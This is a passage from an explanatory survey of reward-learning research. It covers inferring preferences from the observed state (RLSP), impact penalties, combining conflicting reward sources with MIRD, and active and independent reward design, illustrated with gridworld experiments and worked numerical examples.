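RLSP infers that broken trains are bad and gives no weight to the train's location. The train would have gone round whatever Alice wanted, so its location, like dust on a vase, is not evidence of her preferences. Relative reachability also protects the train, because breaking it is irreversible, and the robot takes the same path under both methods.

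Krakovna and colleagues expect RLSP to interfere with changes that the robot didn't cause, because it uses the starting state as its reference. It did not interfere here, but the test was mild because the train runs on a loop and keeps returning to the same place, whereas the customer eating the sushi is a change that can't be undone.

#### Apples in a basket

The apple world has three trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The true reward is 1 per apple in the basket at each step, but the proxy is zero everywhere, so the robot has to infer the whole task from the state it finds.

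RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in the basket, and its robot keeps harvesting. The literal agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. The robot does nothing with the deviation penalty, and it doesn't harvest with relative reachability either.

Neither penalty could have passed this test, because a penalty can only subtract from the proxy. When the proxy is zero, the best possible score is also zero, and a robot can get that by staying put. The result shows that RLSP can find a task that nobody specified, but comparing it with the penalties adds no further evidence.

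#### Batteries

In the batteries world, the train is unbreakable but stops after ten steps without a new battery, and the supply of batteries is never restocked. There were two batteries when Alice started, and the robot finds one left and the train running. The true reward is for keeping the train running and being at the purple door. The proxy reward is the same as the true reward in the easy version, but covers only being at the door in the hard version.

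The literal agent passes the easy version, where the proxy reward is correct, but lets the train stop in the hard one. Both penalties treat using up a battery as damage. In the easy version, the robot still uses one if the penalty is small enough, because the proxy rewards a running train. In the hard version, the proxy gives no reward for the train, so nothing offsets the penalty. With a weak penalty, the robot is as indifferent to the train as the literal agent is, and a strong penalty further discourages it from using the battery.

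RLSP passes both versions. Its robot picks up the battery and waits at the purple door, leaving only to deliver the battery to the train. It can do this because RLSP infers what Alice must have done. The train could not have kept running unless she had put a battery in it, so she chose to use up a battery.

#### A vase that Alice never passed

In the last world, Alice started in the bottom left corner, and her shortest route to the black door went nowhere near the vase. The robot has to go to the purple door, and the vase is in its path. With either penalty, the robot avoids breaking the vase. RLSP infers a weight of nearly zero for breaking the vase, so its robot walks through it.

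This is the earlier case of the vase in the far corner. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that Alice could have broken it only by making a very long detour, and such detours contribute little to the likelihood. Lindner and colleagues say the world demonstrates what an algorithm should not be able to learn. The inference is sound, but the vase still ends up broken because RLSP's single estimate of the weight is zero when there is no evidence.

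No method in the table passes both the hard battery test and the far-away vase test. Penalties for change favour leaving everything as the robot finds it, which is right for the vase but wrong for the battery. RLSP protects something only if Alice's behaviour gives it a reason to, so it uses the battery but breaks the vase.

### Is it necessary to simulate the past?

The simulation would be unnecessary if a robot could simply treat the state it finds as a goal. Lindner and colleagues tested this by weighting each feature in proportion to its value in the observed state. They compared the result with an approximate version of RLSP, which behaved the same way as the original algorithm in every world.

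With the simpler method, the robot broke things in the toy train world. In the batteries world, the method inferred that the robot should not use up batteries, the opposite of what Alice's behaviour implied. The robot did collect apples, but less effectively, because the method also rewarded it for staying near its original location, which kept it away from the farthest tree.

It also broke the vase in the first room, for a more trivial reason. The feature there counts broken vases, and the observed state had none, so breakage got a weight of zero. Lindner and colleagues think the method would probably have passed if the feature had counted intact vases instead. RLSP doesn't have this problem because it compares feature counts between possible pasts. Counting intact vases would only reverse the sign of each difference, and therefore the sign of the weight. These results are better evidence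 for simulating the past than the comparison with the penalties is, because RLSP and this method use the same observed state and differ only in whether they model how it came about.

### Preferences that nobody has

RLSP also inferred some preferences that were not in the true reward. In the first room, it gave a small positive weight to standing on a carpet. Alice had no preference for carpets, but paths to the door at the top usually cross them, and RLSP had only a few possible pasts to infer from.

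In the apple world, RLSP gave a negative weight to apples on trees and a small positive weight to carrying an apple. Alice had to take each apple off a tree and carry it to the basket, so the evidence doesn't show whether she cared about emptying the trees, carrying apples or filling the basket. In the batteries world, RLSP inferred a dislike of batteries as well as a preference for a running train. Shah and colleagues note that the two are almost impossible to tell apart there, since a battery leaves the room only by going into the train.

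The robot still passed because it acted in the same world as Alice. In a room with a bin, a robot whose reward penalizes batteries might throw the spare one away, and one whose reward penalizes apples on trees might pick them even with nowhere to put them. These inferred rewards are like the candidate rewards that give the same values for grass and dirt but different values for lava.

### When the robot doesn't know where Alice started

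In the tests so far, the robot knew Alice's starting state exactly, which a real robot rarely would. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a robot that assumed every starting state was equally likely.

The carpet preference almost disappeared, since many of the newly possible paths didn't cross a carpet. The penalty for breaking the vase in the first room also shrank, because from many starting points Alice would have had no occasion to break it. The weight on apples in the basket fell too, because the basket might already have held one or two, in which case Alice had picked fewer and presumably wanted them less. In the batteries world, the train losing charge now had a very small positive weight, which was odd. The train's charge showed that it had received its battery two steps before the robot arrived. If the train had started with very little charge, Alice must have let it run down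 when she could have supplied a battery sooner. The robot still passed in all four of these worlds.

The robot also avoided its one earlier failure when it was uncertain where Alice had started. If she had started at the purple door, her shortest route to the black door would have gone through the far-away vase. Because the robot considered that possibility, it took the intact vase as evidence that she cared about it, and went around it.

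The evidence is probably weak, as the earlier two-route example shows. Suppose that the vase was in Alice's way from a tenth of the possible starting points, and that from the rest it would have survived regardless. If she doesn't mind breakage, the probability of finding it intact is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.912

If she minds, the probability that the vase is intact is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.881 = 0.988. Seeing the vase intact raises the probability that she cares from 0.5 to only 0.52. This small increase can still change the robot's path if the detour is short and the inferred reward has enough weight in the total reward.

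Shah and colleagues call it counterintuitive that less knowledge gave a better result, and suggest that a known starting state makes RLSP overfit to a few possible paths. They conclude that the choice of prior over starting states needs no particular care. The far-away vase supports that conclusion less well than they suggest. In their gridworld, Alice started in the bottom left corner and never had to avoid the vase. The robot protects the vase because it considers pasts in which she did have to avoid it, and a more accurate belief about where she started would lead the robot to break it again.

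### How long was Alice there?

RLSP also needs an assumed value for T, the number of steps Alice took. To see how much errors in T matter, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP wrong values and measured how much true reward the robot got. They kept the starting state unknown in these tests because, if it were known, Alice often could not have reached the observed state in the assumed time.

Performance fell when the assumed T was too short. If Alice has taken only one or two actions, they could have served many different goals, so the robot remains unsure what she wants.

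When T was too long, the effect depended on the kind of preference. The robot still learned what not to do, since a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that someone is taking care of it. But it became worse at learning what to do, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't be very interested in apples. In the batteries world, a T of 100 meant that Alice must have waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, although the train stops after ten steps without one. No reward explains this well. If Alice cared about the train, she would have acted sooner, and if she didn't, she would have had little reason to act at all.

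The robot may have avoided breaking things partly because of the worlds chosen for the tests. In the two-route example, someone who doesn't mind breaking the vase still goes round it 12 percent of the time. If she did so once and the robot believed that she had done it ten times, the robot would be almost certain that she cared. Overestimating T can therefore lead the robot to infer a firm rule from a coincidence. The tests could not reveal this error because the true reward penalised breakage wherever there was something to break.

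Shah and colleagues found that when T was wrong, performance declined gradually towards what the robot would have achieved with the proxy alone, so using RLSP did no harm. They warned that this may be specific to their gridworlds. People make long plans with many stages, and a robot that assumes too short a T might see only part of a plan and infer a bad reward. The researchers did not know whether this would be a serious problem.

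### How much the tests can support

RLSP has the most passes in the table, but the count means little because Shah and colleagues designed the worlds to show the properties of their method, including one to show its main weakness. More worlds with far-away vases and fewer with batteries would have favoured relative reachability.

The failures also differ in seriousness. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that measuring results against the best possible performance can't distinguish harm from a missed opportunity. They propose comparing results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent, and count anything worse as detrimental. If Alice had finished acting when the robot arrived, as RLSP assumes, relative reachability did no harm in any of these worlds. It left apples on the trees and let the train stop, both of which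 would have happened without a robot. In its single failure, RLSP broke a vase that would otherwise have survived. Someone mainly concerned with side effects could consider that failure more serious than the two tasks relative reachability left undone.

The balance between the proxy and the other term also needed tuning. Shah and colleagues tuned it for the penalties as well as for RLSP. This makes the comparison fair, but it gives every method help that a working robot would lack, because the robot can't check its choices against the true reward. Lindner and colleagues say there is no clear way to set the balance. In their tests they started with the proxy alone and increased the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they knew the proxy led to bad behaviour in every case. The same procedure could make a robot behave worse if its proxy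 were already correct.

Both methods also need a complete model of the world. RLSP needs hand-written features as well. Relative reachability can work without them, but its exact form compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider impractical beyond gridworlds.

These tests also involved no real people. The researchers wrote down Alice's starting state and the state in which she left the world, and RLSP used its own model of how people act to account for the difference. The tests show that the inference works when a world fits that model, but they give no evidence that the rooms real people leave behind fit it.

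## When the instruction and the inferred preference conflict

An instruction usually conflicts with the reward that RLSP infers, because the inferred reward favours leaving the room as Alice left it and instructions are normally requests to change something. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a chore as a change we want to the present state of our house, though most possible changes are bad.

### Adding the rewards or building one into the prior

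Shah and colleagues compared two ways of combining the rewards. The additive method is the weighted sum from their main tests, with λ as the weight on the proxy reward w̃:

w = w_Alice + λw̃

The other method centres RLSP's Gaussian prior on w̃ instead of zero, and the robot uses whatever reward RLSP returns, with nothing added.

The additive and prior-based methods differ in the two-route vase example. With a prior standard deviation of 2 and λ = 1, both give breakage a weight of −2 if the instruction leaves out vases. If the instruction gives breakage a weight of −4, the additive method returns −6 because it counts the same concern twice. The prior-based method returns about −4.35, because someone with a weight of −4 would probably have kept the vase intact anyway, so the intact vase adds little evidence.

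The prior-based method still contains the conflict, although it looks more principled because it is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule. With a prior centred on the proxy, the robot assumes, before it looks at the room, that Alice's own reward is probably close to the one she wrote. Shah and colleagues point out that this is false. She probably wrote the proxy to get the robot to change a room she had already arranged, so the two rewards should differ in a predictable way. But the robot can't drop the assumption, because without a high probability on the proxy, the final reward would give it no reason to do what she asked.

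To compare the methods, Shah and colleagues varied the standard deviation of each prior in the vase, toy train and battery worlds and measured how much true reward the robot collected. The robot often behaved identically under both methods, so they also ran versions in which it chose actions with some randomness. The methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that the additive one was slightly more robust. The additive method also has the practical advantage of working even when the proxy and the inferred reward use different features.

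### Separating the task from the constraints

Some conflicts can't be fixed by adjusting λ. Suppose the robot starts at the black door, where Alice finished, and has ten steps. It has inferred from the room a reward of 1 for each step at the black door and −2 for breaking the vase. The instruction gives 1 for each step at the purple door, which is 3 steps away through the vase and 5 round it. Staying put is worth 10, going round is worth 5λ, and going through the vase is worth 7λ − 2. Going round beats staying only if λ is above 2, and beats breaking the vase only if λ is below 1, so no value of λ produces the right behaviour, which is to go round.

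The trouble comes from the reward for the black door. Alice wanted to go there, but that was her own errand and has nothing to do with the robot's. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting her reward into the task she was performing and the frame conditions, such as not breaking vases, that apply whatever the task. The robot would then plan with

w = w_frame + λw̃

In the example, this removes the reward for the black door, and the robot goes round the vase for any λ between 0 and 1. The split would also address another of their worries, that RLSP can infer tasks as well as constraints, so a robot might pick apples when Alice had asked for something else.

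Shah and colleagues did not build this version, because the robot would need some way to tell the two parts apart. They propose modelling Alice as someone with several goals, or the room as the work of several people with different goals. The constraints would be whatever stays the same across tasks. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed a similar problem for demonstrations, using the example of a car that must avoid an accident scene whatever its destination.

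Later experiments support the idea that varied tasks are needed. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) had a simulated four-legged robot learn the walls of a maze from expert paths. The learner was given the reward for each task and looked for constraints that would explain why the expert had not taken higher-reward routes. It inferred false walls from one task that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, but approximately recovered the maze when it learned from all ten together. Learning constraints from each task separately and then combining them did not work.

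*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) used a split even closer to the one Shah and colleagues proposed. Each simulated robot arm had a known task reward and an unknown "common-sense" reward, in one case for moving at a speed of 0.8. A reward learned from a single task had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true common-sense reward. When the method learned from several tasks, the correlation was 0.88 on a task it had not seen. A new agent trained with that reward moved at 0.69 on average, compared with 0.32 for one trained on the task reward alone.

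Even with varied tasks, an algorithm can misjudge cells that nobody visited. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, mixed twenty unlabelled paths through a small grid, half from a walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. Their algorithm inferred both preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some harmless cells that neither walker had visited. RLSP made the opposite mistake with the far-away vase, when it took a lack of evidence to mean that the person didn't care about the vase. All these methods also had many complete paths to learn from, whereas RLSP has only one state, which would have to contain traces of several different tasks.

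### Alice asks for toast and eats cake

Separating the task from its constraints doesn't help when two sources disagree about the task itself. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from language may be confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices may be confident that she prefers cake. She may have asked for toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to cake in weak moments. Either way, at least one system has a wrong model of Alice.

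The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods. Suppose the robot considers three candidates equally likely at first, and the two systems assign these probabilities to what they observed:

| What Alice wants | Asks for toast | Eats cake | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 | 0.03 |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.00099 | 0.32 |
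| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.65 |

The robot concludes that Alice probably wants pasta, which neither source suggested. Pasta wins only because each source is weaker evidence against it than against the other source's favourite. Without pasta on the list, cake would have a posterior of 91 percent, but only because 0.001 is ten times 0.0001. Those numbers are estimates of how often Alice would do something almost impossible under the model, which is where a wrong model is least reliable. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

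Multiplication can still work with a bad source if enough good ones outweigh it. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combined simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops in this way, then made one source noisier than the system assumed or otherwise miscalibrated it. In two gridworlds, the agent kept at least 90 percent of its performance when the fault was in the comparisons, ratings or stops. When the fault was in the demonstrations, which the system weighted too heavily, the agent kept only 38 percent in one world and 50 percent in the other. Alice's robot has only two sources, so it has no majority of good sources to outweigh a bad one.

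### Four things to ask of a combined reward

Krasheninnikov and colleagues look for a distribution over reward functions that is broad enough to include the true reward, rather than trying to decide what Alice really wants. The distribution is meant for an agent that has to act now but may learn more later. They set out four desiderata for it, assuming that rewards are linear in the features.

The distribution over rewards should be robust to errors in individual weights. If each source has only a few, independent errors in its weights, then wherever the two sources disagree, one of them is probably right. The distribution should therefore include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other. With three disputed weights, there are eight such rewards.

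The distribution should also cover intermediate trade-offs. Suppose an assistant is booking a flight for Alice, and the options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. If the assistant considered only the possibilities that she cares solely about duration or solely about price, it would never choose either middle flight. But the $2 flight is best if she values an hour at $1, and the $6 flight is best if she values an hour at $2.

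The third desideratum is that the combined distribution should preserve what both sources agree on. If both would have a robot use soap when washing dishes, the combined distribution should too, so that the robot can wash them without asking about soap. The strong version applies this to each feature separately, even if the sources disagree about everything else. This is useful but risky, since both sources may be wrong about the same thing.

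Finally, the distribution should be balanced so that the behaviour each source supports comes up about equally often. Otherwise one source can prevail just because its numbers are larger.

Adding the rewards fails most of these tests. It produces a single reward, which leaves the robot no uncertainty, and the source with larger numbers dominates. The robot can even end up choosing something it wouldn't choose under either reward alone. Suppose one meal scores 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 8 under both but leaves the kitchen filthy. Under either reward alone, the robot would choose a meal that leaves the kitchen clean, but under the sum it chooses the third. A weighted sum makes more sense when the robot correctly knows the preferences of two people, because it finds an outcome that can't be improved for one without making the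 other worse off, but here the two rewards are conflicting accounts of what one person wants.

### Mixing behaviour instead of weights

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), the method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, combines what the two rewards would make an agent do. It produces one sample from the distribution as follows:

1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of paths in the training environment. Each comes from an agent following the first reward with probability b, and from one following the second reward otherwise.
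3. Run inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, as if one person with one reward had taken all the paths.

The reward from the last step is the sample, and repeating the procedure with new values of b gives the distribution. Suppose a set contains three paths that make toast and seven that make cake. If these are the only two options and β = 1, the method finds a reward about 0.85 higher for cake than for toast, because a Boltzmann-rational cook with that reward makes cake 70 percent of the time. The result is the same whether the original reward for cake was 10 or 1,000, as long as an agent following it reliably made cake.

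Inverse reinforcement learning of this kind finds a reward whose expected feature counts match those of the paths. Every sampled reward therefore leads to a mixture of the two original behaviours:

φ̃ = α φ̃₁ + (1 − α) φ̃₂

where φ̃₁ and φ̃₂ are the feature counts that the two input rewards produce, and α is between 0 and 1. Since true reward is linear in feature counts, the expected true reward of any mixture lies between those of the two original behaviours. If toast is really worth 5 to Alice and cake is worth 1, an agent following any sampled reward will earn between 1 and 5 on average. It can't do worse than the worse source. But this guarantee holds only in the environment where the method simulated the paths, and is worth little if both sources are bad.

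MIRD satisfies the strong version of agreement, and it is balanced if the distribution of b favours neither source. It is not robust, because it excludes rewards that take one feature's weight from the first source and another's from the second. It also misses some intermediate trade-offs when the sources disagree about more than one feature.

A variant called MIRD-IF, for independent features, changes only the source of the paths. It lists every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other, then simulates paths from the rewards on this list in randomly drawn proportions. This makes it robust to independent errors and covers the intermediate trade-offs, but it satisfies only the weak version of agreement, which applies when every reward on the list leads to the same behaviour. The list also doubles in length with each weight on which the sources disagree.

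### Stopping at the dough

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these methods in a gridworld kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it can't reverse any of these steps. Making dough therefore rules out using that flour for pasta, but leaves the choice between cake and toast open.

The robot needs a planner that values open choices. The researchers adapted attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for reducing its ability to pursue other rewards. For each sampled reward r, the planner compares Q_r(s, a), the value still attainable after action a, with Q_r(s, ∅), the value attainable after doing nothing. It averages the losses and ignores any gains:

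Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)]

The robot then picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − λ Impact(s, a), where λ now sets the size of this penalty. In the original method, the penalty is part of the reward, which discourages an agent from starting any plan that would eventually close off options. Here the penalty affects only the choice of the next action, so the robot can start such a plan and stop just before the step that would close them off.

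Suppose the robot has dough for one dish, half the sampled rewards give 1 for cake, and the other half give 1 for toast. Reward loses 2 percent of its value with each step of delay. Making cake now is worth 0.5 on average, but half the rewards lose 0.98, so the impact, averaged over all the rewards, is 0.49. With λ = 1, making cake scores 0.01 and waiting scores 0.49, so the robot waits. It would make a dish now only if λ were below about 0.02.

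In one test, the first source gave 3 for cake, the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. In another, both sources favoured cake. One of them was a reward of about 0.1 that RLSP had inferred from a cake already in the kitchen. The results were the same in all five runs of each test:

| Method | Cake against toast | Both favour cake |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake |
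| Gaussian around their average | Keeps the flour | Doesn't make cake |
| Equal chance for each mix of weights | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| MIRD | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |

Whether keeping the flour is a success depends on how far the robot should trust its sources. If both weights of 3 are mistakes, Alice wants pasta, and only a robot that kept the flour can still make it. If at least one source is right about what to cook, she wants cake or toast, and a robot that kept the flour has failed to do useful work. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count the test as a failure for MIRD on robustness and a success on agreement.

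The Gaussian method can produce too much uncertainty. Both sources gave cake a positive weight, but the method's distribution for that weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves about a 22 percent chance that Alice dislikes cake. The robot made nothing so that it could still serve Alice if she turned out to dislike cake.

A further test of balance used one source that gave a reward of 1 for toast and another that gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. Adding the rewards always led to toast. Toast won least often with MIRD and MIRD-IF, and MIRD did better than MIRD-IF. MIRD-IF starts with a slight bias toward toast because two of the four possible mixes of weights favour toast and only one favours cake. With both methods, the robot sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough. If the robot made toast in every simulated path in a set, inverse reinforcement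 learning could explain this with a negative weight on cake and dough as well as a positive weight on toast. The robot then avoided making dough.

The simplest of the broad methods gives each mix of weights an equal chance. It did well enough that the researchers also recommend it if preserving options is the only aim. They expect intermediate trade-offs to matter mainly for deciding what to ask, but they did not test this.

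None of these methods can determine whether Alice's words or her habits are the better guide. MIRD gives them equal weight by default, but a friend who knew why she had asked for toast would do better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept this. They argue for a broad distribution because it lets the robot prepare the dough and leave the last step until it knows more. That works in their kitchen because dough keeps and no one is waiting for lunch. If Alice has to leave at noon, waiting also closes off options, and a robot with no one to ask would wait indefinitely. Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that combining the rewards may be the wrong aim, and that the robot should perhaps tell Alice about the conflict and ask her. A robot that has only the sum of the two rewards can't do this, because the sum doesn't preserve the conflict between them.

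## Asking the designer and using several environments

A robot that has several candidate rewards could ask Alice which one is right, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested in their reply about the pot of gold. She can't answer that directly, because she has never written down her true reward. The robot has to find questions that she can answer and that would help it tell the candidates apart.

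### Why one environment leaves so much open

In the grid of twelve cells, with dirt at −1, every weight on grass below −1.5 leads to the same detour, so Alice can't tell those weights apart. A second grid would help. Suppose its detour crosses six cells of dirt and its straight route crosses two of grass. An agent takes the straight route in that grid if the weight on grass is above −3. If Alice's true weight is −2, she wants the detour in the first grid and the straight route in the second, and only weights between −3 and −1.5 produce both.

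Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who watches an optimal agent and can choose the environments it acts in. Some of the observer's uncertainty about the agent's reward is harmless, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so no experiment can tell them apart. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. The harmful kind, experimental unidentifiability, occurs when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment the observer has tried but would lead to different behaviour in another.

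They prove that, for a fixed set of states and actions, an observer who can choose any transitions needs just a small, logarithmic number of environments to remove the experimental kind. The grass example suggests why so few are enough. If Alice's weight is between −9.5 and −1.5, a grid that separates weights above and below −5.5 halves the range, and ten well-chosen grids shrink it about a thousandfold. An observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments can still do nearly as well as possible by always taking the most informative one next.

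Designers rarely choose environments this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose researchers all said they had written a linear reward and then adjusted it by trial and error until the car learned a satisfactory policy. Language models now often do this work, writing candidate rewards, training a policy on each and revising the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports diminishing returns from extra rounds, probably because later rounds mostly adjust coefficients.

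### The overnight flight

*Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, proposed replacing trial and error with a series of questions to the designer. In the paper's example, Alice is writing a reward for an agent that books flights. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. She first penalises only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty of 5 for stops, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. But she has forgotten about overnight legs, and the next flight the agent books is a cheap overnight one.

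Suppose that the training environment had these three flights:

| Flight | Stops | Overnight leg | Value if she minds overnight legs | Value if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | −14 | −11 |
| $7 | 0 | No | −7 | −7 |
| $8 | 1 | No | −13 | −13 |

The agent knows how Alice values prices and stops, and assigns a probability of 0.5 to her minding overnight legs. It assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and could have written a reward that selects any of the three flights. The probability that she would write one selecting the $7 flight is 0.997 if she minds overnight legs and 0.980 if she doesn't. Seeing her proxy therefore raises the agent's probability that she minds them from 0.5 to only 0.504.

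Suppose the agent offers her two rewards, one that selects the $6 flight and one that selects the $8 flight. She would never have written either, but she can say which is less bad, and she picks the second. The probability of that answer is 0.731 if she minds overnight legs and 0.119 if she doesn't, so the probability the agent assigns to her minding them rises to 0.86.

Ordinary inverse reward design can't get this information from Alice, because a designer who can choose any reward will nearly always write one that selects the $7 flight. Taking that option away makes her reveal how she ranks the others. More generally, a perfectly reliable designer who names the best of five proxies can give only five different answers, whereas comparing them two at a time can reveal which of the 120 possible rankings she holds.

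### Choosing a question

Mindermann and colleagues choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, here in bits. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about Alice's answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her true weights w.

The choice between the $6 and $8 flights has an expected gain of 0.30 bits. The choice between the $7 and $8 flights has a gain of zero, because Alice would almost certainly take the $7 flight whether or not she minds flying overnight. The second term matters when she has no preference. If two rewards select identical flights, the agent can't predict her answer at all, so the first term is one bit. But her answer would be just as random if the agent knew what she wanted, so the second term is also one bit and the gain is zero.

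Examining every possible set of rewards would take too long, so the system builds each question greedily, adding whichever reward raises the expected gain most. It draws the rewards from a pool of 100 and computes in advance the behaviour each would produce, so it doesn't have to plan while Alice waits. Short lists also ease the problem with the normalising constant in the designer model, because the constant becomes a sum over a handful of proxies instead of all the proxies she could have written.

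Long lists of rewards may still be hard to judge, especially when the rewards differ in many weights. The system can instead fix most of the weights and ask Alice to set one or a few, for example by moving a slider and watching the behaviour change.

#### Twenty simulated answers

The researchers tested this in two domains. In the first, an agent chooses among 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. The second is "Chilly World", a 10-by-10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, some hot and some cold. The features are the agent's distances from the objects, and the agent should stay near the hot ones and away from the cold ones. In most experiments, the system considered a million candidate rewards and asked 20 questions about a single training environment. After each answer, the researchers measured the agent's regret in 100 new environments, where it planned with the average of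 the posterior.

One experiment tested whether short lists help even when their rewards are chosen at random. The researchers cut the number of candidates to 10,000 so they could also run full IRD, in which the designer picks from every proxy. Full IRD did better on the first question, but after as few as five questions, the short lists led to lower regret. The designer's choices from a long list quickly show the agent which behaviour is best in training, and after that the agent learns more from choices between worse ones.

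Choosing questions by information gain did substantially better still. Its advantage over random questions grew over time, probably because a random question is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains. The greedy method also matched a search through 10,000 random questions.

In another test, the true reward depended on hundreds of interactions between features, but every question was about simple linear rewards. The system could still infer the true reward because it learns from the behaviour each proxy produces, so the proxy and the true reward don't need to have the same form. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident in its answer but still had high regret in new environments. Asking more questions can't help if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one.

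A program answered all of the questions, using the same formula and reliability the system assumed. The results show how much information such answers contain, but not whether people can give them. The researchers suspected that people would choose more accurately from a few rewards than from many, but left testing this to a user study.

Even perfect answers would not have told Rob about lava. The airline in Alice's training environment offered an overnight flight, so the system could construct a question whose answer depended on it. Rob's training environment had no lava, so none of the designer's answers could depend on her view of it. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest designing new environments as a remedy.

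*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Jiang, 2017) describes an agent that works for the same person on a series of tasks. One part of the person's reward stays the same across tasks, and another part is specific to each task. For each new task, the agent proposes what it predicts the person would do. If the proposal is poor enough to surprise the person, they show the agent the best policy. The agent aims to cause as few surprises as possible, so it has to learn the part of the reward that stays the same.

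### One reward for each environment

Designers who use several environments usually look for a single reward that works in all of them. This is tedious, because a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and have the robot work out what the rewards have in common. They call this independent reward design and the usual practice joint reward design.

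The robot treats each proxy as evidence from its own environment and multiplies the likelihoods:

P(w | w̃₁…w̃ₙ, M̃₁…M̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × Π P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ)

This assumes that the designer writes each proxy without regard to the others. Each likelihood comes from the designer model of inverse reward design.

Alice might write a weight of −20 for grass in the grid where she wants a detour and −0.5 in the grid where she wants a straight route. Each proxy works in its own grid but fails in the other. Their average of about −10 also fails, because it produces the detour in both grids. Suppose that the robot considers weights of −0.5, −2 and −20 equally likely, with β = 1, and that Alice could have written a proxy for either route in each grid. A designer with a true weight of −2 would write proxies for these two routes with probability 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.78. The probability is 0.02 for a weight of −0.5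 and practically zero for −20. Although Alice never wrote −2, the robot concludes with 98 percent confidence that it is the true weight.

#### Tests with people

Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person used sliders to design rewards for five grid maps, once with all the maps together and once with one map at a time. The researchers measured regret on 100 new maps. In a second study, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants set one weight each for the distances to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table.

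Independent design did better on every measure in both studies. The F values below compare the difference between the two methods with the variation among the results, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equal.

| Advantage of independent design | Grid, 30 people | Robot arm, 60 people |
|---|---|---|
| Less regret than the joint reward taken literally | F = 10.32, p < 0.01 | F = 38.66, p < 0.0001 |
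| Less regret than the joint reward interpreted with IRD | F = 15.33, p < 0.001 | F = 54.68, p < 0.0001 |
| Less time | F = 4.61, p = 0.04 | F = 10.97, p < 0.01 |
| Easier to use | F = 33.63, p < 0.0001 | F = 40.76, p < 0.0001 |

Averaged over the two studies, people took 51.4 percent less time and their rewards led to 69.8 percent less regret. In the grid study, their average rating for speed and ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

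Independent design divides the work and also treats a written reward as evidence of the true objective. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers also applied inverse reward design to rewards that people had designed jointly. In the grid study, this reduced the regret of the joint rewards, but independent design still had lower regret.

This is the more important result for inverse reward design. The proxy rewards came from people, unlike those in Lavaland. The agent also planned with the average of its posterior, so caution can't explain the improvement. But Ratner and colleagues do not give the size of the improvement in the text, and none of the new maps was designed to contain a terrain that the designer had never seen.

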